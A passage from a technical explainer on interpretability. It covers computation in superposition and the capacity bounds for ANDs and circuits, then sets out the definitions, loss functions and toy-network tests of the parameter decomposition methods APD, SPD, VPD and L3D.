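This limit is compatible with the pairwise-AND result, although for 100 neurons *n*²/log *n* is about 1,500, far below 499,500. The two results rest on different assumptions, which Shi and colleagues note is often the only reason that bounds on reading stored features seem to conflict. The pairwise-AND layer always computes every pair, so its parameters don't have to specify which pairs to compute. The read-off vectors that pick out individual ANDs also lie outside the network, and 499,500 vectors of 100 numbers hold far more information than the layer does. A later layer that used particular ANDs would need its own weights to select them. Adler and Shavit say that an earlier version of the pairwise-AND construction beats their lower bound,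 and that it represents its inputs and outputs separately, without superposition.

Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to the bound. It computes any list of *m*′ ANDs in a fixed number of layers, using on the order of √*m*′ × log *m*′ neurons and *m*′ log² *m*′ parameters. In its simplest form, both input features of each AND feed into a random set of neurons assigned to that AND. Hänni and colleagues assign a random set of neurons to each feature and use the overlaps between sets to read pairs. Adler and Shavit's method suits features that appear in few ANDs, while Hänni and colleagues' method suits features that appear in many. Adler and Shavit's full algorithm therefore groups the ANDs by how often their features are used, with the cutoff at *m*′^(1/4) uses, or ten for a list of 10,000 ANDs.

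Their network also thresholds the values after each stage, which removes the noise exactly, so error doesn't accumulate across layers. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) credits this thresholding with raising the capacity from about *d*^1.5 to nearly *d*².

Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimate, up to logarithmic factors, of the number of features a network computes. Doubling the width of a layer roughly quadruples its number of weights, so it should also roughly quadruple the number of functions the layer can compute. The number of features a layer can store may grow exponentially with width, so most of them could never take part in a computation.

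This also gives some support for using larger dictionaries. Hänni and colleagues recommend that the number of latents grow with the square of the number of activations. The largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained already had half that square. For a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions, the recommended number would be 100 million. A dictionary of that size might have room for everything a layer computes, but the extra room doesn't prevent absorption or ensure that training with different seeds produces the same latents.

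The bounds apply to logical functions of sparse features. With *v* active features, the network size the construction requires grows by *v* × 2^*v* and a logarithmic factor. Without the logarithmic factor, the increase is 8 times for two active features and 10,240 times for ten. The lower bound is also weaker if the network may give its outputs in any order.

### Packing whole circuits into one network

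*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extends the same idea from ANDs to arbitrary small networks, or circuits. It considers *T* circuits of *n* parameters each, with at most *k* circuits in use on any input, and argues that one large network with roughly *k* × *T* × *n* parameters, up to logarithmic factors, could compute them all. The number of circuits a network can hold therefore grows with its number of weights, not its number of neurons.

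Part of the original derivation was wrong because the construction let errors grow too much from layer to layer, but the conclusion held. Linsefors and Bushnaq corrected the derivation in *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025), which describes networks made only of MLP layers. The large network has *D* neurons per layer, each circuit has *d*, and at most *z* circuits are active at once.

Suppose *D* is 10,000, *d* is 10, *z* is 2 and there are 4,000 circuits. Together the circuits have 40,000 neurons per layer, four times as many as the network, so they have to share its neurons. If each circuit neuron is copied onto ten network neurons, each circuit uses 100 network neurons, and each network neuron holds copies from about 40 circuits. Linsefors and Bushnaq place the copies so that neurons in the same circuit never share a network neuron and any two neurons from different circuits share at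 most one. Averaging a circuit neuron's copies then recovers its value with only a small disturbance from other circuits.

From the second layer onward, the weight matrix of the large network is

*W* = *E*₁*w*₁*U*₁ + *E*₂*w*₂*U*₂ + … + *E*ₜ*w*ₜ*U*ₜ

with one term for each circuit. For each circuit, *U* reads its activations from the previous layer by averaging over the copies, *w* holds the circuit's own weights, and *E* writes the result to the circuit's neurons in the next layer.

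The same formula shows where the original error calculation went wrong. The activations of an unused circuit are close to zero, but its weights are still part of *W*. A little signal leaks from the active circuits into unused ones that share their neurons. At the next layer, the unused circuits' weights process the leaked signal and write the result back into the active circuits as noise. This noise first appears at the second layer, so a toy network with one layer of computation doesn't have it.

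Without suppression, the noise would grow by a factor of about √(*Td*/*D*) per layer, which is 2 in this example. Linsefors and Bushnaq avoid this by assuming that small disturbances don't activate unused circuits. If a neuron serves only unused circuits, its input stays below zero and the ReLU blocks the noise, so noise can pass only through the neurons of active circuits. They also change which circuits share neurons at every layer, so that the same circuits don't repeatedly interfere with each other. The typical error in an active circuit at layer *l* is then on the order of √((*l* − 1)*zT*) × *d*/*D*. In the example, this is about 0.09 at the second layer and 0.18 at the fifth, relative to a signal of 1.

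Allowing for the worst cases, the number of circuits can be at most *D*²/(*z*²*d*²), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With these widths, that is 250,000 circuits, compared with 1,000 if each circuit had its own neurons. If the network only had to store the circuits' inputs, without computing with them, the corresponding formula would give more than 10²⁶.

### The case for parameter vectors

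Each circuit contributes one term to every weight matrix. If all the network's weights are written as one long vector, the terms for circuit *t* form a vector *P*ₜ of the same length, and the whole network is

θ = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₜ

Each of these vectors is a parameter component as defined in parameter decomposition, a vector in the space of all the weights that carries out one mechanism. The vectors match the circuits exactly. Neurons and single weight matrices would be poor units for this network, because each neuron belongs to 40 circuits and each matrix contains part of every circuit.

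Bushnaq and Mendel also argue that there is no superposition in parameter space. Every operation takes some minimum number of bits to specify, so a network can't contain more separate operations than its parameters can store. Features, by contrast, can outnumber a layer's dimensions. In the example, there are 4,000 circuits, while each weight matrix alone has 100 million entries. The circuits' parameter vectors aren't necessarily perpendicular, but a shortage of dimensions doesn't force them to overlap.

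Circuits in the construction can also take forms that an activation dictionary would handle badly. A circuit can start and finish at any depth, so the residual stream at one layer might hold many partial results that are hard to interpret. A circuit's internal values also needn't be sparse or lie along single directions, so it could work directly with a curved structure, such as a circle representing the days of the week. A parameter vector would still cover the whole circuit, because it includes the circuit's weights at every layer and doesn't depend on how the circuit represents its values.

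Bushnaq and Mendel suggested that if real networks share this structure, the right optimisation procedure might recover the circuits from their parameters θ. Apollo Research was already trying such a procedure when they wrote, and the attribution-based method came later.

### Why this doesn't settle how trained networks work

Summing to the original weights is weak evidence that a split is correct, because the same weights can be split in many ways. We know the correct split here only because the network was built from circuits chosen in advance. A researcher studying a trained network starts with θ and doesn't have the matrices *E*, *w* and *U*.

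It may be unclear what counts as one circuit. A reader of the 2024 post asked what distinguishes two small networks connected in series from one bigger network. There is a reason to separate the two small networks if some inputs use only one of them, but if both always run together, the formula works equally well with one vector or two.

The construction also relies on assumptions that may not hold in language models. Linsefors and Bushnaq assume that few circuits are active at once, that unused circuits stay at exactly zero apart from noise, and that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. They say a more complicated construction could do without the last two. The first assumption, sparsity, is harder to give up, and Bushnaq and Mendel admit that nobody knows whether real data is sparse in a way that would lead training to produce such circuits. They say their conclusions about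 real networks should be taken with "a heavy pinch of salt".

In this construction, few neurons are active on any input, whereas about 20% of MLP neurons in GPT-2 are. Linsefors and Bushnaq reply that the construction's low activity is a side effect of blocking noise with single ReLUs. Two neurons can together compute ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1), which is flat below 0 and above 1, so a network could block noise while many neurons are active. Their reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test by counting active neurons. Linsefors predicts more specifically that each circuit will use only a small share of a layer's neurons, because any connection that carries signal also carries noise.

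A more immediate problem is how wide the network has to be. *Rotations in Superposition* (2025) describes an attempt to build such a network by setting the weights of an MLP by hand so that its circuits rotate two-dimensional inputs. In a comment, its author reported that the revised framework works when *T*(*d*/*D*)² is below 0.004, and that this left little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop. At that threshold, a network must be more than 250 times as wide as its circuits to hold more of them than it could by giving each circuit its own neurons. The example with 10,000 neurons could hold just under 4,000 circuits, compared with the 250,000 that the formula gives without constants and logarithms. The threshold may not apply to other kinds of circuit, but it suggests that the advantage of superposition is modest except in very wide layers.

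None of these proofs shows that training would find such a solution. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that the constructions generally rely on weights that are mostly zero, and describes dense circuits in a toy version of the pairwise-AND task. Trained examples of computation in superposition are still rare, but *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports a 50-neuron network that appears to compute 100 functions this way when trained with a loss that heavily penalises large errors.

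## How a mechanism is defined and found in the parameters

To decompose a trained network, researchers need a definition that singles out one way of splitting the weights and a procedure for finding it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced both with attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). The later stochastic and adversarial methods (SPD and VPD) kept most of the definition but changed the procedure, because APD was hard to run and only loosely checked whether its results met the definition.

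### The three criteria

The components must sum to the network's weights. As few of them as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input. Each should also be as simple as possible, meaning that it has a low rank and spans few layers. (The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one pieces that add up to it.)

Each of these criteria rules out a useless decomposition that satisfies the others. If components didn't have to be simple, the whole network could count as a single component, and every input would need only that one. If inputs could need any number of components, the individual neurons could serve as the components. If the components didn't have to sum to the weights, they could be small networks trained separately to imitate the original.

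*Interpretability in Parameter Space* justifies the criteria with the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of some data is the shortest. Suppose a network has 1,024 rank-one components, and recording one component's contribution to an output takes 16 bits. Recording every component's contribution takes 16,384 bits per input. If only five components contributed, listing just those five takes 130 bits, with 10 bits to identify each one and 16 bits for its contribution.

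Now suppose two of the five are always active together. Treating them as one component of rank two saves an index, so the pair takes 42 bits instead of 52. In general, the description length for one input is

Σ (log₂ *C* + α × rank)

summed over the active components, where *C* is the number of components, α is the number of bits per contribution, and the rank is added up over all layers. The first term favours using few components and the second favours simple ones.

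How finely the network is divided depends on α, which sets the strength of the penalty on rank. If α is zero, all the components merge back into the original network, and if it is very large, every component stays at rank one. Researchers therefore have to choose α, much as they have to choose the size of an activation dictionary. But α has a narrower role than dictionary size, since it only determines whether pieces that often work together count as one component or several.

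### When a component counts as unused

Removing all the supposedly unneeded components at once and checking whether the output changes is too lenient a test of whether they are needed, because their effects can cancel. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens. It gives each a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Component A adds 2 to the first token's logit and component B subtracts 2 from it. The logits are 2 and 0 whether both components are present or both are removed, but removing only one would change them.

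| Components kept | First token's logit | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 0.88 |
| Neither | 2 | 0.88 |
| A only | 4 | 0.98 |
| B only | 0 | 0.50 |

Removing both components leaves the output unchanged, so the lenient test would call both unused, even though each has a large effect. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require every set of components that includes the important ones to reproduce the output. They call a decomposition with this property mechanistically faithful. In symbols,

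*f*(*x* | *m*₁*P*₁ + *m*₂*P*₂ + …) ≈ *f*(*x* | θ)

must hold whenever each important component has *m* = 1 and each of the others has any *m* from 0 to 1. Partial ablations count too. By this standard, A and B are both important. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* had already stated a similar condition, but APD didn't enforce it directly.

The condition also rules out decompositions unrelated to how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a lookup table. For each training input, someone makes up a low-rank component that produces the network's output on its own, and marks it as important only for that input. They then add a final component, equal to the network's weights minus all the others, and mark it as never important. The components sum exactly to the weights, and each input needs only one simple component. But the components can be made without looking inside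 the network, and they don't explain how it handles new inputs.

The lookup table passes the lenient test because its component for the current input is built to give the right output on its own. It fails the stricter test, which also requires the output to stay correct with a second input's component left in, or with half of the final component left in. Each made-up component substitutes for the whole network, so adding two together would usually give the wrong output for both inputs.

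If a decomposition meets the condition, researchers can combine explanations of single predictions into an explanation of a broader behaviour. For example, if components 3 and 8 are enough for one input, and components 8 and 20 are enough for another, then 3, 8 and 20 together must be enough for both.

All this assumes that mechanisms combine by addition in parameter space. The circuits-in-superposition constructions satisfy this, apart from some noise. Whether trained networks also satisfy it is an empirical question.

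### APD: full weight vectors and gradients

Testing every combination of ablations is impossible. With 100 unneeded components there are about 10³⁰ subsets, even without partial ablations. APD estimates each component's importance instead. It starts with a fixed number of components, each a vector as long as the network's full list of weights, and repeats four steps:

1. Run the original network on an input and compute the gradients, which show how fast each output changes as each weight changes.
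2. For each component, multiply its weights by the gradients and add up the results. This estimates how much each output would change if the component were gone. The root mean square over all outputs is the component's attribution.
3. Add together the *k* components with the largest attributions and run the network with only those weights.
4. Adjust the components to reduce the loss.

The loss is

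‖θ − Σ*P*‖² + β × *D*(original output, output from the top *k*) + α × Σ|λ|^*p*

The first term measures how far the sum of the components is from the weights θ. In the second, *D* measures the difference between two outputs, for example with the KL divergence. This term trains the selected components to reproduce the network's output without the other components. In practice, APD selects the largest attributions across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more components than others.

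The third term is the Schatten-norm penalty, which favors active components with low rank. Gradient-based training can't reduce a matrix's rank directly, because rank only takes whole-number values. The penalty instead sums the matrix's singular values λ, each raised to a power *p* below 1. Singular values are the strengths of the rank-one pieces found by singular value decomposition. With *p* = 0.5, a matrix with one singular value of 2 has a penalty of 1.41, while a matrix with two singular values of 1 has a higher penalty of 2, even though the singular values have the same total.

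In some experiments, the loss also compared activations inside the network, since different computations can produce the same output. This is difficult to get right because unused components add noise to the activations of a network that computes in superposition, so a good decomposition shouldn't match those activations exactly.

APD's gradient-based attributions can be badly wrong. Suppose an attention head gives two tokens scores of 10 and 0, so nearly all its attention goes to the first, and one component is responsible for the entire score of 10. The softmax is saturated, meaning small changes to the score have almost no effect. Based on the gradient, removing the component would reduce the first token's share of attention by about 0.0005, but the real reduction is 0.5. An error like this leads APD to select the wrong components and then train them to perform the wrong function.

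Every component also took as much memory as the whole network. Researchers had to choose *k*, the typical number of active components, before they knew anything about the network's mechanisms, and the results were very sensitive to *k*.

### SPD: rank-one pieces and random ablation

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) addressed these problems by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. A matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions, so the method can still find mechanisms in superposition. A subcomponent of a 768 × 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers to store, while the full matrix takes 2.4 million. The later VPD decomposition had 38,912 subcomponents, which took about 121 million numbers in total. APD stores each component as a full weight vector, so the same number of components would have taken over a trillion.

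SPD also replaces attributions with a learned prediction of each subcomponent's causal importance, *g*. If *g* is 0, it should be possible to ablate the subcomponent by any amount without affecting the output. If *g* is 1, it shouldn't be possible to ablate it at all. A very small neural network predicts each *g* from the dot product of the incoming activations with the direction the subcomponent reads. Each training step then works as follows:

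1. Run the original network on an input and predict *g* for every subcomponent.
2. Draw a random number *r* between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent and compute its mask, *m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by its mask, add the results to form new weight matrices, and run the network with those.
4. Compare the two outputs, then adjust both the subcomponents and the networks that predict *g*.

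With *g* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, the mask is 0.6. The lowest value the mask can take is *g*, so a subcomponent with *g* = 0.2 can lose up to 80% of its strength, while one with *g* = 1 loses none.

The loss has four terms. One is the squared difference between the weights and the sum of the subcomponents, as in APD. Two measure how much the masks change the output, one with every layer masked and the other with one layer masked at a time. The latter is included because masking every layer at once gives a noisy training signal. The last term is the importance penalty, Σ*g*^*p*. Without it, training could set every *g* to 1, so that nothing was ablated and the output was always correct.

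In the example with A and B, suppose SPD wrongly gives both a *g* of 0. Their random masks will usually differ, and the logit will shift by 0.67 on average. Raising both values of *g* lowers the loss. SPD tests ablations directly during training, whereas APD's developers had used random ablations only to check finished decompositions. One of the developers, Stefan Heimersheim, suggested using the ablations in training.

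In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest several reasons why SPD is more reliable than APD. Researchers no longer have to guess how many components will be active. They still have to choose the strength of the importance penalty, but the results are less sensitive to that choice. SPD can also correct a subcomponent whose importance is zero, whereas APD trained only the components it selected.

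SPD also fixed shrinkage, a problem in which APD's simplicity penalty made the components' weights too small and so conflicted with the requirement that they sum to the original weights. SPD penalises *g* instead, which does little harm to the weights. If *g* falls from 1 to 0.95, the subcomponent loses at most 5% of its strength and may lose none.

The importance penalty also discourages splitting subcomponents needlessly. If SPD splits a necessary subcomponent in half, both halves are still necessary, so the penalty rises from 1 to 2. By contrast, in an activation dictionary with a squared penalty, replacing one latent of strength 1 with two identical latents of strength 0.5 would reduce the penalty from 1 to 0.5.

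### VPD: searching for the worst ablations

Random masks can miss combinations of ablations that do a lot of damage. Suppose 100 subcomponents each add 0.02 to a logit, another 100 each subtract 0.02, and SPD has marked all of them as unimportant. Random masks typically shift the logit by only about 0.08, which training could easily leave uncorrected. Ablating all the negative ones and keeping all the positive ones would shift it by 2. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition of their language model on random masks alone, they found ablations that did far more damage than the random ones.

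VPD therefore searches for damaging masks by projected gradient ascent. It computes how the difference between the two outputs changes with each *r*, moves every *r* in the direction that increases the difference, and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1. VPD then trains the subcomponents and importance predictions to keep the difference small under these masks. Starting a new search for every batch of text would take a lot of compute, so VPD keeps the values of *r* from the previous batch and updates them with three more steps. Random masks remain in the loss with equal weight, partly because training can stall early without them.

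VPD also includes a remainder Δ for each matrix, equal to the original weights minus the sum of the subcomponents. SPD's subcomponents summed to the weights only approximately, and the difference could contain something the network needed. With Δ included, the sum is exact. VPD fixes the importance of Δ at zero, so the search can remove any part of it. If Δ does something useful, removing it changes the output and increases the loss. A further penalty on the squared size of Δ keeps it small.

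The complete loss is

0.5 × adversarial error + 0.5 × random-mask error + 0.0002 × importance penalty + 0.0001 × frequency penalty + 10⁷ × Δ penalty

The coefficients come from the 67-million-parameter model. They differ so much partly because the terms are on very different scales. The frequency penalty addresses a problem that using rank-one pieces does not solve.

| Aim | APD | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
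| Sum to the weights | Squared error | Squared error | Exact, with a small remainder |
| Few needed per input | Top *k* by attribution | Penalty on *g* | Penalty on *g* |
| Reproduce the output | Selected components only | Random masks | Random and worst-case masks |
| Simple | Schatten-norm penalty | Rank one | Rank one, with a frequency penalty |

Several smaller changes made the method work on a language model. SPD ran the model separately for each layer, which here would have required 24 extra runs per step, one for each weight matrix. VPD instead masks a random selection of matrices in a single run. SPD also let masks fall slightly below zero, which made training unstable. Preventing this removed most of the spurious splitting that SPD showed when its importance penalty was too strong.

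The exponent *p* in the importance penalty now falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the penalty at *p* = 2 and about 0.4 at *p* = 0.4. The higher exponent makes training easier, while the lower one brings the penalty closer to a count of active subcomponents and pushes small importances to zero.

The importance predictor also became much larger. SPD's small networks each received only one subcomponent's input, although whether a subcomponent matters can depend on what later layers do with its output. VPD uses a single transformer that takes the inputs to all 24 matrices. Based on the dimensions in the paper, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model being decomposed. It can also use later tokens, which the language model can't. The description-length formula doesn't count the predictor, but the predictor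 has limited ability to make a poor decomposition score well because it sets only the minimum value of each mask and the search determines the rest.

### Why rank one is not simple enough

A rank-one piece can contain several mechanisms. If two rank-one pieces read different directions but write to the same one, their sum is also rank one, because it reads the sum of the two directions and writes to the shared one. The sum is also rank one if the pieces read the same direction but write to different ones.

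Bushnaq and colleagues describe a construction called ping pong superposition, which fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers of width 21, with only one circuit active at a time. The circuits come in groups of eight that share the neurons they read from or write to. Adding the eight circuits in a group gives one rank-one matrix, which is important whenever any of the eight is. A decomposition into eight merged pieces therefore needs one active piece per input, just like a decomposition into 64 separate circuits, so the importance penalty is the same for both.

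The frequency penalty breaks the tie by multiplying each subcomponent's importance by log₂(1 + *n*), where *n* is its total importance over the batch. Suppose a batch has 6,400 tokens and each circuit is active on 100 of them. If each merged piece is active on 800 tokens, the penalty is log₂ 801, or about 9.6 per token. With separate circuits it is log₂ 101, or about 6.7, so training favours splitting the groups.

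Real decompositions showed signs of the same problem. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the dot product with the incoming activations was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. These subcomponents would be as hard to interpret as a mixed neuron.

Description length also gives a reason to use the logarithm. Small errors in a subcomponent's weights affect the output every time it is used, so frequently used subcomponents need more bits of precision. The number of extra bits grows roughly with the logarithm of how often the subcomponent is used. Still, the formula was chosen largely by trial and error and may not be the best one.

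Penalising frequent use could cause training to split a general mechanism, such as one used on half of all tokens. The requirement that unimportant pieces can be ablated in any combination should prevent this. If one rank-one matrix performs the same computation on all those tokens and is split into two weaker copies, both copies are needed each time, so the total penalty rises.

### Grouping subcomponents into components

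A subcomponent belongs to one matrix, while a mechanism may span several matrices and have a higher rank. SPD's developers grouped the pieces by hand, which they could do because they knew the mechanisms of their toy networks. VPD comes with a clustering algorithm that uses the same description length as before. The total cost of a grouping is

Σ *s* × (log₂ *k* + α × rank)

where *k* is the number of groups and *s* is the number of tokens on which a group is active. A group counts as active if any of its members has an importance above 0.01.

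Suppose again that there are 1,024 groups and α is 16. Two rank-one pieces are each active on 100 tokens. Kept separate, they take 200 × 26 = 5,200 bits. If they are active together on 80 of those tokens, a merged group would be active on 120 tokens and take 120 × 42 = 5,040 bits, so they should be merged. If they overlap on only 70 tokens, the merged group would take 5,460 bits, so they should stay separate. Merging takes fewer bits when the overlap is more than about 76 tokens.

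The algorithm starts with each subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time. It usually picks at random from the five or so merges that leave the fewest bits, because always taking the best one can lead to a poor final grouping. It continues until only one group is left, then returns to the point where further merging stopped reducing the number of bits.

The clustering algorithm only groups pieces that are active on the same token. Attention often matches a query at one token with a key at another, so the algorithm might never group the query and key pieces of one mechanism. Clustering after training also makes the earlier ablation test too strict, because the search during training can remove one piece of a mechanism and keep another when it should remove them together.

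Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and seldom used the clusters, because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own. Their analyses therefore mostly concern subcomponents, which are simpler than mechanisms as originally defined. Finding mechanisms that span several layers was one of the main theoretical reasons to look in parameter space, but the clustering step that should recover them is the least developed part of the method.

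### Weak points in the definition

Requiring complete robustness to ablation can rule out a good decomposition. Suppose 200 subcomponents belong to circuits that an input doesn't use, and each shifts a logit by 0.02 as noise from sharing neurons. About half the shifts are positive and half negative, so they nearly cancel. A search that chooses masks separately for this input could still remove all the negative shifts and raise the logit by about 2. The requirement would then count all 200 subcomponents as important, although the network hardly uses them.

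The signs of random noise change from one input to the next, unlike those of a real flaw. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the search use the same masks for a whole batch when they evaluate a decomposition. Masks that exploit the noise on one text will have little effect on the others, while a systematic flaw will show up on many. Using shared masks also matches how people would use a decomposition. Someone removing a model's knowledge of biology would ablate the same subcomponents on every text, and that choice is unlikely to match the noise on any particular text.

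The VPD paper has no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. It suggests requiring robustness to the ablations that people are likely to perform. This is sensible for someone editing a model, but it makes mechanistic faithfulness depend on the intended use. The published VPD decomposition fails under long searches, so whether it counts as faithful depends on how much robustness is required.

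Redundancy causes the opposite problem, where a researcher misses a mechanism that the model runs. Suppose two tokens start with logits of 0, and two mechanisms each add 6 to the first token's logit. The first token's probability is almost 1 with both mechanisms and still 0.998 with either one alone. The importance penalty favours marking only one of them as important, so the researcher would miss the other. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* found that a decomposition missed many redundant attention subcomponents in a toy model built to have them. It also found preliminary signs of the problem in one of two language-model decompositions.

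It is also unclear whether researchers should look for short descriptions of weights. They ultimately want to understand the computation, and a few simple weight matrices could interact in complicated ways when the non-linear function at a shared neuron combines their effects. Bushnaq and colleagues call description length in weights "merely a proxy measure" and say that nobody yet has a general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

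Another drawback of using rank to measure simplicity is that it depends on how a network arranges its layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* points out that two networks could carry out essentially the same computation, one within a single layer and the other across several. The second may have a higher total rank, so the method would treat it as more complex. SPD and VPD also tend to favour mechanisms within a single layer, because each additional matrix adds at least one subcomponent to the importance penalty.

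These methods rest on a deeper assumption that networks have separable mechanisms and use different parts of themselves on different inputs. The assumption is partly testable, because decomposing a network that used everything on every input should leave most subcomponents important on most inputs, or else give poor reconstructions. A sparse and accurate decomposition would be evidence for separable parts, but it wouldn't show that they are the only way to divide the network. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that calling the components "ground truth" mechanisms requires first accepting that networks outside toy settings have such mechanisms.

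### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

Other methods search parameter space without ablating anything. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduced L3D, which looks for directions in parameter space that strongly affect the output on some inputs and barely affect it on others.

For each input, L3D measures the difference between the network's output and a reference, which is the network's output on another, randomly chosen input. It then computes the gradient of that difference with respect to every weight. The gradient shows how to change the weights to move the first output toward or away from the reference. The L3D paper also discusses using a uniform output or the average output as the reference, but it favors real outputs because a uniform one ignores the training data and an average may not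 resemble anything the network produces.

L3D then treats these gradients much as a TopK autoencoder treats activations. It converts each gradient into a short list of numbers, one for each learned direction, keeps the largest across the batch, and tries to reconstruct the gradient from those. Training minimises the relative error

‖gradient − reconstruction‖ / ‖gradient‖

The learned directions, called subnetworks in the paper, have low rank and can span several layers. To test one, a researcher shifts the network's weights slightly in that direction and checks which outputs change.

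Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions. L3D found five directions in parameter space, one for each feature. Shifting the weights along one of these directions mostly changed the network's outputs on inputs containing that feature. The reconstruction error was 19%, which they attribute to interference when several features are present. They also report early results on a real transformer and an image classifier.

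L3D's directions do not have to sum to the network's weights, so they may not account for the whole network. Their signs are also arbitrary, because a direction and its opposite describe the same sensitivity. Moving far enough along a direction could switch off a feature in the toy network, but the L3D paper warns that this is harder in networks where the effects of a change are less regular. L3D relies on gradients to predict the effects of larger changes, and these predictions can fail when a softmax is saturated, as they do in APD.

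## Tests on small networks whose mechanisms are known

Nobody knows which mechanisms a language model contains, so researchers can't check a decomposition of one against the correct answer. For a very small network, they can sometimes work out how the weights ought to divide and then measure how close a method comes. APD and SPD were both tested this way. A method that fails on a toy network is unlikely to work on a larger one, but a method that succeeds may still fail on a language model, because toy inputs are sparse and independent by design and a language model's mechanisms may not separate as neatly. Researchers can also use the known answer to decide when to stop adjusting a method's settings, which they can't do with a language model.

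### Five features in two dimensions

The first test uses Elhage and colleagues' network, which compresses five features into two dimensions and recovers them. It computes

output = ReLU(WᵀW*x* + *b*)

The 2×5 matrix W maps the five inputs to two activations, and its transpose Wᵀ maps those back to five outputs. Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature, and the five columns point to the corners of a pentagon.

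Suppose every column has length 1, every bias is −0.31, and only the first feature is present, at strength 1. The first output is then 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. The outputs for the two neighbouring features receive 0.31 each, which the bias cancels, and the other two receive −0.81 each, which the ReLU sets to zero. Only the first column is needed to produce these outputs. If we replace the other columns with zeros, the first output is still 0.69, and the other four are still zero because they receive only the negative bias.

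*Interpretability in Parameter Space* therefore proposes five mechanisms, each a matrix that keeps one column of W and has zeros elsewhere. These rank-one matrices add up to W, and the network needs only the ones for the features present in a given input. Singular value decomposition would split W into at most two rank-one matrices.

APD found five components that closely matched these columns in direction. The average cosine similarity between a column and its best-matching component was 0.998 (an angle of under four degrees). However, the components were too short, averaging 0.893 times the length of their columns. In a larger version with 40 features in 10 dimensions, the cosine similarity was 0.996 and the length ratio was 0.935.

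SPD later fixed this shrinkage. The components still added up to W, so the missing part of each column must have ended up in other components. Besides the simplicity penalty, APD's developers suspect that interference between features contributed to the shrinkage. Components trained to reproduce that interference may each have picked up a little of the other columns.

Getting this result took a lot of tuning. With five features, APD worked only after its developers computed the attributions from the decomposed network instead of the original, a change that didn't help in other settings. They think the heavy interference in two dimensions caused the difficulty, and they had less trouble with larger toy networks. They could tell the change was an improvement because they already knew what the components should look like.

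The test also can't show an advantage over activation dictionaries, because each component writes to one of five directions in the two-dimensional activation space, and a good dictionary would learn the same five. APD recovered features that the network stores in superposition, but the network does almost nothing with them except read them back out.

### One hundred functions, fifty neurons

A second network used to test APD was designed to do more computation. It has 100 inputs, each usually zero and otherwise between −1 and 1, and it must output *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each. A fixed random matrix gives each input its own direction in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. A single MLP with 50 neurons reads the stream and adds to it, and the transpose of the random matrix maps the stream to the outputs. The stream already carries *x*, so the MLP must compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50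 neurons.

The trained network seemed to treat all 100 functions alike, with several neurons contributing to each. Its average error was lower than it would have been if each of the 50 neurons had computed one function and the other 50 functions had been ignored. The APD paper calls this compressed computation. It avoids the term "computation in superposition" because the solution may depend less on sparse inputs than the theory would predict.

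The developers gave APD 130 components because some tend to "die" during training, meaning that no training input activates them any more. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions. To check the match, they calculated each neuron's contribution to each function by multiplying how strongly the neuron reads the function's input by how strongly it writes to the function's output. The components used largely the same neurons as the original network. Shrinkage appeared here too, mostly because APD selects a fixed number of components per batch. When a batch contained fewer active inputs than that number, APD spread a single function over several components.

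The developers then tested the components by ablation. In one example, they turned on a single input and ran the network 10,000 times, removing a random half of the components each time. The output barely changed in "scrubbed" runs, which always kept the component for the active input, but was badly wrong in "anti-scrubbed" runs, which always removed it. The same pattern held on average over ordinary training inputs.

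However, the errors in the scrubbed runs fell into two clusters, one low and one noticeably higher. Some components partly computed a second function, so removing one of them raised the error whenever the second function's input was active. Anti-scrubbed runs that kept these components had lower error for the same reason. The components had therefore only partly specialised. Early experiments suggested that restricting them to rank one might help, and SPD later adopted this restriction.

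A third network spread the same task over two MLPs of 25 neurons each. With 200 components, APD again found components for individual functions, and these used neurons in both layers. This matters for the theoretical case because a dictionary for a single layer can't represent a component that spans layers. The result was messier than with one layer, as more components computed two functions and some functions needed several components.

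### SPD on the same networks and on harder ones

SPD got better results on these tests with less tuning. On the network with five features, Bushnaq and colleagues gave it 20 subcomponents. Five of them matched the columns of W, and the other 15 ended up close to zero. This result held across random seeds, and the shrinkage seen in the earlier tests nearly disappeared.

A harder version of the task inserts an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, between W and Wᵀ. The correct decomposition of W stays the same. The identity matrix treats every feature alike and should count as one mechanism, so this version tests for feature splitting. A transcoder trained on such a layer could keep improving its sparsity by adding narrower latents, whereas SPD's importance penalty should discourage extra pieces.

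| Network | APD: cosine, length ratio | SPD: cosine, length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | failed | 1.000, 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | failed | 1.000, 1.031 |

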